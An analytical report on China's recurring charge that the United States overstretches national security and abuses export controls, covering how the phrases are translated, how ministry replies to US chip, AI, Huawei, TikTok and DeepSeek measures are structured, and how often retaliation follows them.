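# China's charge that the United States overstretches national security in its chip and AI controls

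## What the phrases mean and where they came from

The Chinese government regularly accuses the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" (泛化国家安全概念), meaning that US officials label ordinary trade or technology a security matter so that they can restrict it. It usually also accuses the United States of "abusing export controls" (滥用出口管制), meaning that it limits what companies may sell abroad in order to hold back a competitor rather than to prevent military use. Chinese spokespersons have used these phrases or close variants in response to US measures on AI chips, the telecoms company Huawei and the video app TikTok.

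A recent case began on 16 November 2026, when the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Among other things, the rule requires a licence for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day with both charges: 泛化国家安全概念，滥用出口管制 (overstretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls), as quoted in *美国限制远程获取先进半导体，商务部回应* (2026) on the Phoenix news site (凤凰网). China's Foreign Ministry had used the first phrase five days earlier, according to 每经网's *外交部：坚决反对美方泛化国家安全概念 无理打压中国机构* (2026), and older headlines on that business news site show the ministry using it twice in August.

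### The ministries and the US rules

Two Chinese ministries make the charge. Spokespersons for the Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) take reporters' questions at regular press conferences. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which also runs China's export controls, answers US trade measures at its own press conferences or in short written remarks.

The main US office is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. These controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. 中国贸易报 (2018), a Chinese trade newspaper, described the procedure. A US exporter first checks whether the product is on the Commerce Control List. If it is, the exporter checks whether the list restricts that product for the destination country, and if so applies for a licence unless an exception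 applies. The newspaper counted 17 exceptions, including those for civilian end users and replacement parts. The controls also cover re-export from one foreign country to another, and some products that companies in third countries make with US technology. Chinese officials call this reach beyond US borders "long-arm jurisdiction" (长臂管辖).

Once BIS puts a foreign organisation on the Entity List, suppliers need a licence to send it listed US goods and technology. This can be very serious for a company that depends on American parts. A similar US measure in 2018 nearly forced the Chinese telecoms company ZTE to shut down for a time (Zhang, Ye and Mo, 2019, *U.S. Measures to Blacklist Huawei ‘Disgraceful’*).

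### One Chinese phrase, several English ones

| Chinese | Literal meaning | Usual English |
|---|---|---|
| 泛化国家安全概念 | to generalize the concept of national security | overstretching the concept of national security |
| 滥用出口管制 | to use export controls to excess | abusing export controls |
| 长臂管辖 | long-arm jurisdiction | long-arm jurisdiction |
| 经济胁迫 | economic coercion | economic coercion |
| 贸易霸凌主义 | trade bully-ism | trade bullyism |
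| 科技霸凌 | science-and-technology bullying | tech bullying |

The verb in the first phrase, 泛化, combines a character meaning "broad" or "general" with a suffix that works like the English "-ize". It means applying a concept to more and more cases. "Overstretching" is a freer translation that implies the concept has been taken too far.

Translators did not settle on "overstretch" at once. On 16 May 2019 the MOFCOM spokesperson Gao Feng criticised the US measures against Huawei, and his remark appeared in at least three English versions. The ministry's transcript, *Regular Press Conference of the Ministry of Commerce (May 16, 2019)* (MOFCOM, 2019), has "generalizing the concept of national security". The state news agency's report, *China against 'national security' concept generalization* (Xinhua, 2019), uses the noun "generalization". *US urged to ensure lawful rights of firms* (Ma, 2019),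 in the state newspaper China Daily, refers to "abusing" the concept.

China Daily's *China firmly opposes US bullying of non-US enterprises* (2020) rendered an MFA spokesperson's August 2020 reply on TikTok as "stretched the concept of national security". By December 2023, "overstretching" was in use, and Wang's *China opposes US' limits to its semiconductors* (2023) used it for a MOFCOM reply on semiconductors. The wording still varied a year later, when China Daily's *Washington abusing restrictive measures* (2024) reported that the ministry had accused the United States of "constantly expanding" the concept.

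The verb 泛化 still had no fixed English translation in the November 2026 replies, which are available in both languages. The MFA's Chinese, reported in *外交部：美国横加干涉中国同其他国家开展正常贸易与科技合作，是典型的经济胁迫* (2026) by the business news site 第一财经 (Yicai), has 不断泛化国家安全概念. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) translated this as "repeatedly overstretched". MOFCOM used the same verb a few hours later, but Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) translated it as "generalized", the word used in 2019.

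A search for "overstretching" alone will therefore miss the 2019 Huawei reply and some replies from last month. The Chinese verb, 泛化, is a better but imperfect search term. "Generalizing" almost certainly translates it. "Stretched" and "expanding" probably do too, but Chinese officials have also used plainer verbs for "expand" and "abuse", and a reader can't tell from an English text alone which verb the speaker used.

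### From steel to Huawei

China was making this complaint before it adopted the current wording. In September 2017 a US government panel that screens foreign investment ruled against a Chinese company's purchase of Lattice Semiconductor, an American chipmaker. Xinhua's *China opposes protectionism in guise of security reviews* (2017) reports Gao Feng's response that every country has the right to examine investment in sensitive sectors but should not use that power as a tool of protectionism. Gao was disputing how far governments' security interests extend, not whether they exist.

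A fuller argument came the following February, over steel and aluminium. The US Commerce Department had investigated imports of both metals under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows import restrictions on national security grounds, and concluded on 16 February 2018 that the imports threatened US security. Wang Hejun, head of MOFCOM's trade remedy and investigation bureau, responded on the ministry's website the next day, according to the dates Yicai Global gives.

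In the statement, which Kankanews carried in Chinese, Wang first said that most of the imported metal was low-grade or mid-grade material for civilian use, and that the United States already protected its producers heavily with anti-dumping and anti-subsidy measures. Wang then argued more generally that "national security" is very broad in scope, has no uniform definition and is extremely easy to abuse (极易造成滥用), and that the trading order would suffer badly if other countries copied the United States. SteelOrbis, a steel industry news service, published much the same in English, including the promise of "necessary measures" that still ends many Chinese replies.

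Wang's statement does not use the word 泛化, and its argument differs slightly from the later charge. Wang saw the problem as the vagueness of the term "national security", which any government could exploit. The later charge, that a government is overstretching the concept, assumes that the concept has proper limits.

In June, when the US government announced tighter security reviews of investment, MOFCOM said it would continue to oppose the use of national security to limit foreign investment (Zhong and Ren, *China to keep close tabs on US investment strategy*, 2018). In September, the Chinese government published a long white paper on the trade dispute, available in both Chinese and English (新华网 [Xinhua's website], *关于中美经贸摩擦的事实与中方立场*, 2018). In it, the government accused the US administration of abusing the concept of "national security" (滥用"国家安全"概念) for trade protection and of arbitrarily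 expanding the concept's scope (随意扩大国家安全概念范围).

The evidence in the white paper was again about goods. The government called it absurd to link steel or cars to national security, since steel is a basic raw material and cars are ordinary consumer products. It cited the American economist Chad Bown, who had pointed out that about 98 percent of US passenger car imports came from the European Union, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Mexico. It also noted that nine members of the World Trade Organization had brought cases against the metal tariffs by August 2018. The argument was fairly strong, since most of the car exporters were American allies.

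Export controls appeared in the same white paper, but under a different heading. The Chinese government treated them as an example of long-arm jurisdiction, which it defined as extending "one's tentacles beyond one's borders" through domestic law. It counted 1,013 entities worldwide on the Entity List as of 1 August 2018 and complained that BIS had recently added 44 Chinese ones. It objected that the United States used the controls to consolidate its technological lead and so damaged the development rights of poorer countries. In September 2018, the government had most of the elements of the later formula but had not yet combined the two charges.

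The verb 泛化 and the subject of AI both appear two months later. On 19 November 2018 BIS published a notice naming fourteen areas of emerging technology that it might control, and sought public comment by 19 December on how to identify them, as Clifford Chance's *US Commerce Department forecasts increased national security controls on emerging technology* (2018) explained. The areas included artificial intelligence and machine learning, microprocessors, advanced computing and robotics.

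MOFCOM's answer appeared in 中国贸易报 on 27 November. The ministry argued that countries achieve national security under conditions of openness. It said that generalizing the concept of security (泛化安全概念) and setting up unnecessary barriers to normal trade helps neither security nor the growth of trade. The phrase has "security" where later statements have "national security", but the sentence before it makes clear that the ministry meant national security. BIS had only asked a question at this point and had not restricted anything, so this is an early case of MOFCOM using the charge against a proposal. The ministry still does so. In April 2026 it opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" in its remarks on the MATCH Act, an export control bill that had only just passed a committee of the US House of Representatives.

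The newspaper printed the ministry's words in a commentary by Qin Xia. The headline said that technology export controls should not generalize "national security", but Qin was calmer. Qin noted that the fourteen areas covered nearly every important field of technology, but expected the controls to fall mainly on high-end military uses. Qin wrote that Qualcomm, Broadcom and Micron each earned more than half of their revenue in China, and that strict limits on civilian products would be hard to carry out. The forecast now looks wrong, because BIS controls chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies.

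In March 2019 Qian Keming, a vice-minister of commerce, still used the older wording, objecting to "the abuse of security review" in several countries, according to China Daily. China made the two main charges together two months later, over Huawei.

On 15 May 2019 President Trump signed an executive order that declared a national emergency over the security of telecoms infrastructure. It prepared the way for the commerce secretary to stop US companies from installing equipment from suppliers under a foreign adversary's control (Brown and Lim 2019, in *SinoTech*). The order concerned what Americans could buy from Huawei. The same day, the Commerce Department addressed what they could sell to it by announcing that it was adding the company and 70 of its affiliates to the Entity List.

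At MOFCOM's press conference on 16 May, a Reuters reporter asked about Huawei, and Gao Feng addressed the executive order and the Entity List separately. On the executive order, he repeated the 2018 line that nobody should abuse the concept of national security or use it as a tool for trade protectionism. On the Entity List, he said that China opposed unilateral sanctions under any country's domestic law, and added, "We stand against generalizing the concept of national security and abusing export control policies." The MFA called the measures "disgraceful" the same day.

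The joint sentence suited the Entity List well. It lets a spokesperson dispute both the reason for a listing and the instrument used, so it can be repeated for any company without discussing what the company has done. MOFCOM did roughly this in September 2025, when it responded to a new batch of listings by applying both charges at once to Chinese entities in semiconductors, biotechnology, aerospace, trade and logistics.

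Neither the November 2018 example nor the May 2019 one is proven to be the first. Gao introduced the point about abusing "national security" with the words "As China has repeatedly stressed", so MOFCOM already regarded at least that part as an established position, and earlier examples of 泛化 may well exist in Chinese-language briefings. The order of events is more certain than the exact dates. Chinese officials first developed the complaint over investment and metals, then applied it to technology.

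Wang Hejun had questioned whether "national security" has a definition at all. In June 2019, a Chinese commentary on the Huawei measures and the metal tariffs, republished in English by the state broadcaster as CGTN's *The phony excuse of national security* (2019), argued instead that the concept has "clear connotations and boundaries" and that the United States had ignored them. But the commentary's definition included "sustainable economic and social development" and "other important national interests", and a definition that broad would allow many trade restrictions.

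### Bullying and coercion

The charge of "tech bullying" (科技霸凌) grew out of a broader charge about trade. The September 2018 white paper had a chapter on the US administration's "trade bullyism" (贸易霸凌主义), which covered tariffs, export controls and complaints about Chinese industrial policy. In May 2019 Gao Feng spoke of "bullyism and maximum pressure" when discussing tariffs, but did not use the word "bullyism" in the answer on Huawei. The MFA applied the charge to the treatment of a technology company in August 2020, when the spokesperson Wang Wenbin called the US treatment of TikTok "a blatant act of bullying".

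China's replies on chips have usually used the adjective "unilateral". MOFCOM complained of unilateral bullying in December 2024 and again in May 2025, after the US Commerce Department issued guidance against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world. Xinhua's *China calls U.S. attempt to ban Chinese chips "unilateral bullying and protectionism"* (2025) takes its title from the May reply. The September 2025 remarks contain the phrase "unilateralist and bullying practices". In November 2026 the MFA instead used "economic coercion" (经济胁迫).

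Neither 科技霸凌 ("tech bullying") nor "economic bullying" appears in any of these replies. A dozen or so statements, several of them in English translation, cannot establish when an official first used either term. They do suggest that "tech bullying", though a fair description of what the ministries allege, is a less common label than "unilateral bullying".

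## How a reply is built, from chip rules to app bans

Most Chinese replies to US chip controls have the same few parts, and MOFCOM's statement of 2 December 2024 has all of them. The statement is also easy to check against events because the ministry retaliated the next day.

### What MOFCOM was answering

On 2 December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a package of rules meant to hold back China's production of advanced chips. *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that AI processors need. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including chip factories, toolmakers and investment companies. It extended US jurisdiction to certain chipmaking machines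 built in other countries, if the seller knows they are going to China and they contain any US-made chips.

MOFCOM had most of its reply ready four days before the rules came out. On 28 November a reporter asked the ministry about an email in which the US Chamber of Commerce predicted that Washington might blacklist as many as 200 Chinese chip companies. According to the ministry's transcript, *MOFCOM Regular Press Conference (November 28, 2024)* (2024), the spokesperson He Yadong answered with both charges and a warning about supply chains, then promised "necessary measures" if the United States went ahead.

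### The statement, part by part

The English translation on a brokerage site, Longport's *The spokesperson of the Ministry of Commerce answered reporters' questions* (2024), gives the statement in this order:

1. MOFCOM describes the measure. It has "noted" the new controls on equipment and memory chips, counts 136 Chinese entities among the new listings, and objects that the United States is interfering in China's trade with third countries.
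2. It makes the charge. The rules are "a typical act of economic coercion", and the United States keeps broadening the concept of national security, abusing export controls and bullying others unilaterally.
3. It states its position: "China firmly opposes this."
4. It describes the harm. The chip industry is highly globalized, so the controls obstruct normal trade, undermine market rules and threaten supply chains. American companies suffer too.
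5. It promises to take "necessary measures" to protect China's rights and interests.

The order was different in the English-language state press. Xinhua's report, which the magazine Beijing Review carried as *China firmly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control measures* (2024), opens with China's opposition and puts the charge second, as a news story normally would. The order of the parts in news reports therefore means little when comparing replies.

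Only the description of the measure is specific to these rules, and MOFCOM had used much of the rest before. In October 2023, after BIS tightened its rules on AI chips, the ministry also accused the United States of abusing both the national security concept and export controls, noted that the industry is highly globalized, and promised "necessary measures" (Global Times, *China hits back at intensified US chip export controls*, 2023). The ministry did not give figures for the harm in either reply, or discuss the military uses of advanced chips, which were BIS's stated reason for the December rules.

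The MFA gave its own version on 3 December, when a reporter from the news agency AFP asked what the promised measures would be. The spokesperson Lin Jian said that China had lodged "serious protests" and repeated the two charges, adding "illegal unilateral sanctions" and long-arm jurisdiction. Lin said that China would do "what is necessary", according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on December 3, 2024* (2024), the MFA's transcript. Lin gave no details, although MOFCOM announced a retaliation the same day.

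### The mineral ban and its suspension

In its announcement, MOFCOM banned all exports of dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, to US military users or for military purposes. It also banned, in principle, all exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and ordered stricter checks on graphite. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the full text as *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024).

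Gallium and germanium are used in chips, fibre optics and military equipment. The United States bought about half its supply of both metals directly from China, according to US Geological Survey figures cited by Kurtenbach (2024) in *China bans exports to U.S. of key high-tech materials*. Exporters already needed licences before the ban. Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, records Chinese controls on gallium and germanium from July 2023, on graphite from October 2023 and on antimony from August 2024. The ban went further by refusing exports to the United States specifically.

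MOFCOM cited China's national security and non-proliferation obligations as grounds for the ban and did not call it retaliation. But its spokesperson began explaining the decision with the familiar charges that the United States had "generalized the concept of national security" and abused export controls, Global Times reported. The newspaper also quoted Chinese experts who called the ban a countermeasure to the chip rules. The timing and target strongly support that reading, since the ban came one day after the rules and applied only to the United States.

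Two days later a reporter asked MOFCOM about the US State Department's condemnation of the ban and its promise to prevent further "coercive" measures. In *Ministry of Commerce holds Regular Press Conference (December 5, 2024)* (2024), He Yadong answered by repeating the charges against the United States, which MOFCOM was now using to defend China's own export controls as "reasonable".

On 3 December four Chinese industry associations also published statements urging Chinese companies to reconsider buying American chips. CSET's *Four Chinese Industry Associations Issue Statements Condemning U.S. Sanctions* notes that the Communist Party controls all such associations, so these statements were probably part of the official response.

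The ban lasted less than a year. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce in South Korea in October 2025. On 9 November MOFCOM suspended the part of the notice that covered gallium, germanium, antimony, superhard materials and graphite, until 27 November 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The White House announced that China would issue general licences, which it called the "de facto removal" of all controls imposed since 2023, but China published no comparable account, as the think tank CSIS points out in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*. Exporters still needed licences from Beijing, Mining Technology reported, so MOFCOM could still slow shipments.

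On 24 November 2026 MOFCOM extended its suspension of some dual-use export controls until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Analysts quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) linked the new date to the timing of the truce. The ban on exports to US military users has stayed in force throughout, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

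### What stays the same and what changes

The ministries did not always accuse the United States of overstretching national security at once. After BIS restricted chips and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022, the MFA spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of abusing export controls out of a wish to keep its "sci-tech hegemony". The Independent's *China lashes out at latest U.S. export controls on chips* (2022) does not quote Mao using the word "overstretching". Two days later, MOFCOM also complained of technological hegemony, but its reply, as Liu (2022) reported it in *China harshly rebukes US' chip export controls*, was fairly conciliatory. It welcomed the removal of nine Chinese entities from another US list and ended by calling on all parties to cooperate on supply chains.

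By 14 October, Mao was using both charges. The MFA's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 14, 2022* (2022), also includes the phrase "bullying practices in sci-tech", which is close to "tech bullying". Mao promised to work with other countries against such practices and did not threaten retaliation.

The table compares seven MOFCOM replies. The ministry said in each that it opposed the US measure.

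| US measure and date of reply | Charge | Harm | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, 10 October 2022 | "Hegemony" in science and technology | Supply chains, trade order, US exporters | Call for cooperation |
| Tighter chip controls, 18 October 2023 | Both charges | Supply chains, market rules, US firms | "Necessary measures" |
| HBM, tools and listings, 2 December 2024 | Both charges | Supply chains, trade order, US firms | "Necessary measures" |
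| Entity List additions, September 2025 | Both charges | Supply chains, global markets, companies' rights | "Necessary measures" |
| MATCH Act, 25 April 2026 | Both charges | Supply chains and trade order, if the bill becomes law | "Closely monitor", then "necessary measures" |
| Closing of chip "loopholes", 4 June 2026 | Abusing export controls on the "pretext of national security" | Supply chains, trade order, Chinese firms | Demand that the US correct its practices |
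| Remote-access rule, 17 November 2026 | Both charges | Supply chains, trade order, market rules | "Countermeasures" if the US persists |

Supply chains appear in every row. Mentioning them lets China speak for other countries whose companies make or buy chips, as well as for itself. The ministry mentioned losses to American business in its 2022, 2023 and 2024 replies but not in the later ones. It may have given up on American companies as allies, though seven texts are too few to be sure.

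MOFCOM also adds a sentence or two about current diplomacy. In September 2025 it asked why the United States was imposing sanctions just before trade talks in Spain. In November 2026, according to Global Times, it complained that the remote-access rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents. The charge itself hardly changes, so these additions are probably a better guide to what the ministry wants at the time.

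### Whether the ending predicts action

The phrase "necessary measures" does not commit China to any particular action or date, but action has followed several of the replies that end with it. The Chinese government announced its graphite controls two days after the October 2023 reply. The mineral ban came one day after the December 2024 reply.

The September 2025 case is less direct. That month MOFCOM opened an anti-dumping investigation into whether American companies were selling certain analog chips, which handle continuous signals such as voltage, at unfairly low prices. The ministry introduced the case by saying that the United States had "overstretched the concept of national security, abused export controls" and suppressed China's chip and AI industries. It then gave the evidence, saying in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Initiation of an Anti-Dumping Investigation* that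 imports of the chips had risen by 37 percent between 2022 and 2024 while their prices had fallen by 52 percent.

Those figures are relevant to a dumping case, but the security charge has no bearing on whether American companies sold chips too cheaply. The ministry also said that Chinese companies had applied for the investigation and that it would follow World Trade Organization rules. But by opening with the charge, the ministry invited readers to see the case as a reply to Washington.

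Timing can also make a measure look more like a reply than it is. On 8 October 2025, the US Commerce Department announced another batch of Entity List additions, and MOFCOM answered with the same formula. The ministry also issued six export control announcements dated 9 October, which it suspended a month later under the truce. Officials are unlikely to have drafted all six overnight, so the new listings may have affected the timing of the controls but probably did not cause them.

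In the summer of 2026 China again warned before it acted. In July MOFCOM promised "all necessary measures" over a US plan to investigate Chinese AI companies and perhaps sanction them. On 5 August China announced tighter export controls on drones and their key components, a national security review of imported printers and copiers, and the addition of six US entities to its countermeasure list. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) described the package as an answer to "a series of US restrictions", so it was not a reply to the AI plan alone.

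The latest threat is the clearest case of one without action. On 17 November 2026, the MFA promised "necessary measures" against the remote-access rule, while MOFCOM used the stronger word "countermeasures". Trump and Xi were due to meet days later, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*. No countermeasure seems to have followed by early December. Instead, a week after its threat, MOFCOM extended the suspension of the mineral ban. Three weeks is a short time, and the threat applied only if the United States persisted, so the ministry may still act.

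The MATCH Act has not yet tested the ending of China's reply. MOFCOM promised in April to watch the bill's progress and assess its effects. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that members of Congress moved in July to put three export control measures aimed at China into the annual defence bill, and that Beijing objected again. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for a slate of chip bills that members want in the final package, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). None of this is law yet, so "closely monitor" is a fair description of what China has done so far.

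On this evidence, the ending is a weak guide to what China will do. An export ban followed "necessary measures" in 2024, but no action has so far followed the stronger "countermeasures". The state of relations seems a better guide. China imposed the mineral ban shortly before a new US president, who was already threatening tariffs, took office, and it held back in November 2026 during a truce and around a summit. But the August package also came during the truce, so that explanation is incomplete. The cases are also biased, since journalists report retaliation but rarely report that a threat came to nothing.

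On 4 June 2026, MOFCOM spokesperson He Yongqian responded to the closing of "regulatory loopholes" in US chip rules by urging Washington to correct its practices. Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) quotes no promise of measures. MOFCOM can evidently leave out the threat at the end of a reply when it wants to, so its absence may carry some information.

### From chips to apps and AI models

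Chinese officials use a modified version of the same formula for software. The MFA accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security over TikTok in August 2020, and again in February 2023, after Congress and more than half of US states had banned the app from government devices. Mao Ning said the US government was "abusing state power to suppress other countries' companies" and asked how unsure of itself a superpower must be to fear an app that young people like. Fortune reported the remarks in *China says TikTok bans by U.S. government show American 'fear'* (2023).

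Here "state power" replaces "export controls", which would not have applied because Washington was restricting the use of a Chinese product, not the sale of an American one.

The replies to the US ban on DeepSeek, a Chinese company that makes openly available AI models, show the same substitution. On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security made public an order that bars federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove those they have. The order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek. US officials cited the company's servers in China and the possibility that Chinese authorities could access sensitive American data, according to *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026), an Associated Press story.

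The Foreign Ministry's reply the next day was brief. Mao Ning said China opposes overstretching the concept of national security and turning technology and trade into political issues, and promised to protect Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026). The headline of Chan's *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (2026), in Fortune, attributes the phrase to the company, but it came from the ministry.

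MOFCOM replied at greater length the same day. It called the order a typical case of overstretching national security and "abusing administrative means" to suppress Chinese companies. It complained of damage to fair competition and to AI cooperation between Chinese and American companies, but did not mention supply chains, the only topic common to all its replies on chips.

The ministry also defended the companies' conduct, which it does not do in the chip replies. It cited China's Cybersecurity Law and Personal Information Protection Law and said that Chinese AI companies provide safe services and obey the law wherever they operate. This is closer to an argument than most of the formula because it responds to a stated US concern, but the answer is incomplete. US officials worried that Chinese authorities could obtain data from a company's servers, and MOFCOM does not deny that they could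 in the remarks reported in Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026).

MOFCOM then asked Washington to use the two countries' new dialogue on AI. It promised "all necessary measures", but only against actions that "substantively" harm China's interests. That condition makes it easy for MOFCOM to do nothing about a ban that covers only US civilian agencies and their suppliers.

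## How state media repeat the phrases, and their part in the AI arms-race story

Most readers learn of the ministries' charges from news stories, not official transcripts. The state news agency Xinhua often writes these stories, and other outlets reprint them.

State media and government sites republished Xinhua's English report on MOFCOM spokesperson He Yongqian's remarks of 4 June 2026 almost unchanged. The remarks were about US moves to close "regulatory loopholes" in chip rules. The report, *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026), appeared on the government portal China.org.cn on 5 June, and Beijing Review and a Gansu provincial government site also ran it. Beijing Review changed "on Thursday" to "on June 4" in the first sentence. Otherwise the three versions differ only in how the headline abbreviates "United States".

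The reprints also keep Xinhua's unclear attribution. The claim that the United States "has repeatedly abused export controls in the name of national security" appears without quotation marks, and He's name comes only at the end of the next sentence. A skimming reader could easily mistake the accusation for Xinhua's own reporting.

Chinese-language sites can reprint a Xinhua story within minutes. On 17 June 2026 a reporter asked the MFA spokesperson Lin Jian about reports that the US Commerce Department had delayed putting several Chinese companies on the Entity List. Lin answered with both charges, although the reports were of a delay. Xinhua's website posted a one-paragraph story at 15:27. A Jiangsu newspaper's site ran the same paragraph at 15:29 and a Guangzhou newspaper's site at 15:36, both under Xinhua's headline. One answer can therefore quickly fill a page of search results, so the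 number of hits for a phrase is a poor guide to how often officials use it.

### The charge in other languages

Xinhua also translates the remarks. On 17 November 2026 the MFA spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised the new US rule on remote access to chips. Xinhua's Russian service published Guo's remarks that evening, and the Arabic edition of People's Daily Online carried Xinhua's Arabic version the next day. Both include the two charges, "economic coercion", long-arm jurisdiction and the promise of necessary measures. The translators rendered the verb 泛化 differently, as they had in two earlier replies.

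| Remarks | Language | Translation of 泛化 | Meaning in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2026 | Korean | 일반화 | generalize |
| 5 August 2026 | Italian | estensione abusiva | abusive extension |
| 17 November 2026 | Russian | обобщали | generalized |
| 17 November 2026 | Arabic | توسيع بشكل مفرط | excessively expanding |

The Italian wording comes from state radio broadcaster CRI's *La Cina si oppone all'abuso del concetto di sicurezza nazionale* (2026), and the Korean from Xinhua's Korean service. The Arabic and Italian wordings are openly critical, like "overstretching", but the literal Russian and Korean wordings do not sound like much of an offence.

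The English wording has also varied, but a bilingual edition of China's 2025 white paper on national security (Foreign Languages Press, 2025) uses "overstretching the concept of national security" for the related phrase 安全泛化.

### Commentary that argues the case

Reprints add no reasons to the charge. Opinion pieces do, though some are hardly longer than the ministries' own remarks. Six days after He Yongqian spoke, the news site Beijing Bulletin carried a Xinhua opinion item, *National security -- Washington's catch-all excuse*. In two short paragraphs, Xinhua conceded that security concerns "deserve to be taken seriously" but warned that the term "national security" loses credibility when it covers almost any field where companies compete. Xinhua conceded more than most spokespersons do, but it did not examine any US measure or say which concerns it would accept.

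Gao and Bu (2025), scholars at Chinese universities, made a fuller argument in *Ballast blowup*, published in China Daily in August 2025. They use the academic term "securitization" to mean redefining economic topics as security concerns through the language of national security. They begin with the period when China and the United States treated trade as "ballast" that steadied their political relations. As China grew, they argue, American leaders began to care less about whether trade made both countries richer and more about which of them gained more. In their account, cutting trade openly would have angered American businesses and allies, so Washington used the language of security to justify restrictions and build support for them.

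Gao and Bu date the policy to before the 2018 tariffs. They cite the 2017 US National Security Strategy and the idea that "economic security is national security", and they see the same approach under both Trump and Biden. That sequence is real, but it fits another explanation equally well, which is that US officials may have concluded that trade with China had become a security problem. Gao and Bu themselves say that, from the American side, trade might transfer critical technology to China. They do not explain how to tell a pretext from a sincere fear, and they give no figures for their claim that the policy has cost the United States more than it has cost China.

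### How often officials use the phrases

An English-language search found no published count of how often the phrase "overstretching the concept of national security" is used, though one may exist in Chinese. Two groups of scholars have studied large numbers of MFA press conferences, but they measured tone rather than counting the phrase.

Mochtak and Turcsanyi (2021), in *Studying Chinese Foreign Policy Narratives*, collected 22,946 pairs of questions and answers from the ministry's English transcripts, covering October 2002 to December 2020. They recovered older transcripts from the Internet Archive because the ministry's website kept only about two years of them. They warn that the ministry edits the transcripts and may omit passages, so the collection shows what the ministry wanted the public to hear. They scored the answers about the United States using a dictionary of positive and negative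 words. The tone improved until 2011, then worsened under Xi Jinping, and did so faster after 2018.

Lim, Ito and Zhang (2025), in *Unpacking China's Wolf Warrior Diplomacy*, published by the Japanese research institute RIETI, searched 34,607 questions and answers from 1997 to 2023 for abrupt changes in the average tone towards members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The tone turned more negative in July 2019 and again in early 2020, then became slightly milder after September 2022. They think, but do not claim to have proved, that the main cause was tighter Communist Party control of the ministry, beginning with the appointment of a party secretary from outside the diplomatic service in January 2019.

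The RIETI team also used a statistical model to find the words that best predicted harsh answers between January 2020 and September 2022. None of 泛化 (overstretch), 滥用 (abuse) and 霸凌 (bullying) is among the top hundred. The word 打压 (suppress), which often appears in the same replies, ranks fifth. The other three may still have been common, because the model selects words that distinguish harsh answers from the rest and could miss a phrase that spokespersons use in both.

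Neither study counts the phrase, includes MOFCOM or covers any year after 2023. But the dates they found suggest that the phrase is not just a by-product of harsher diplomacy. MOFCOM was already making both charges in May 2019, two months before the MFA's tone hardened, and both ministries kept making them after it eased.

The next table lists 14 statements from April to early December 2026, in place of a count. They come from searches for the phrases and for Chinese replies to US technology measures. Each statement is listed once, however many outlets carried it.

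The subjects go well beyond chips. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US overstretching national security concept* (2026) reports that the MFA made the charge in April over a US plan to stop Chinese laboratories testing electronic devices for the American market. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. overstretching concept of national security* (2026) reports that it did so in July over a ban on importing humanoid robots. Global Times' *China opposes practice of overstretching national security concept* (2026) covers a reply in late August on foreign equipment in the US power grid. The newspaper also reported an August reply on optical transceivers, which send data through fibre-optic cables. This reply is probably the 5 August statement that CRI carried in Italian.

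| Date in 2026 | Ministry | Subject | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April | MFA | Chinese testing laboratories | Overstretching |
| 25 April | MOFCOM | MATCH Act | Both |
| 4 June | MOFCOM | Chip "loopholes" | Abusing export controls |
| 17 June | MFA | Delayed Entity List additions | Both |
| 29 July | MFA | Humanoid robots | Overstretching |
| 5 August | MFA | Probably optical transceivers | Overstretching |
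| 27 August | MFA | Power-grid equipment | Overstretching |
| 20 October | MFA | DeepSeek | Overstretching |
| 20 October | MOFCOM | DeepSeek | Overstretching |
| 12 November | MFA | A university's reported chip purchases | Overstretching |
| 13 November | MFA | Chip bills in Congress | Abusing export controls |
| 17 November | MFA | Remote-access rule | Both |
| 17 November | MOFCOM | Remote-access rule | Both |
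| 3 December | MFA | Nvidia chief's hearing in Congress | Neither |

The overstretching charge appears in 11 of the 14. The ministries added the charge about export controls in four of those 11, all concerning American limits on what Chinese companies may obtain. They left it out when Washington was restricting Chinese products or services in the United States, which fits the pattern in the replies on TikTok and DeepSeek.

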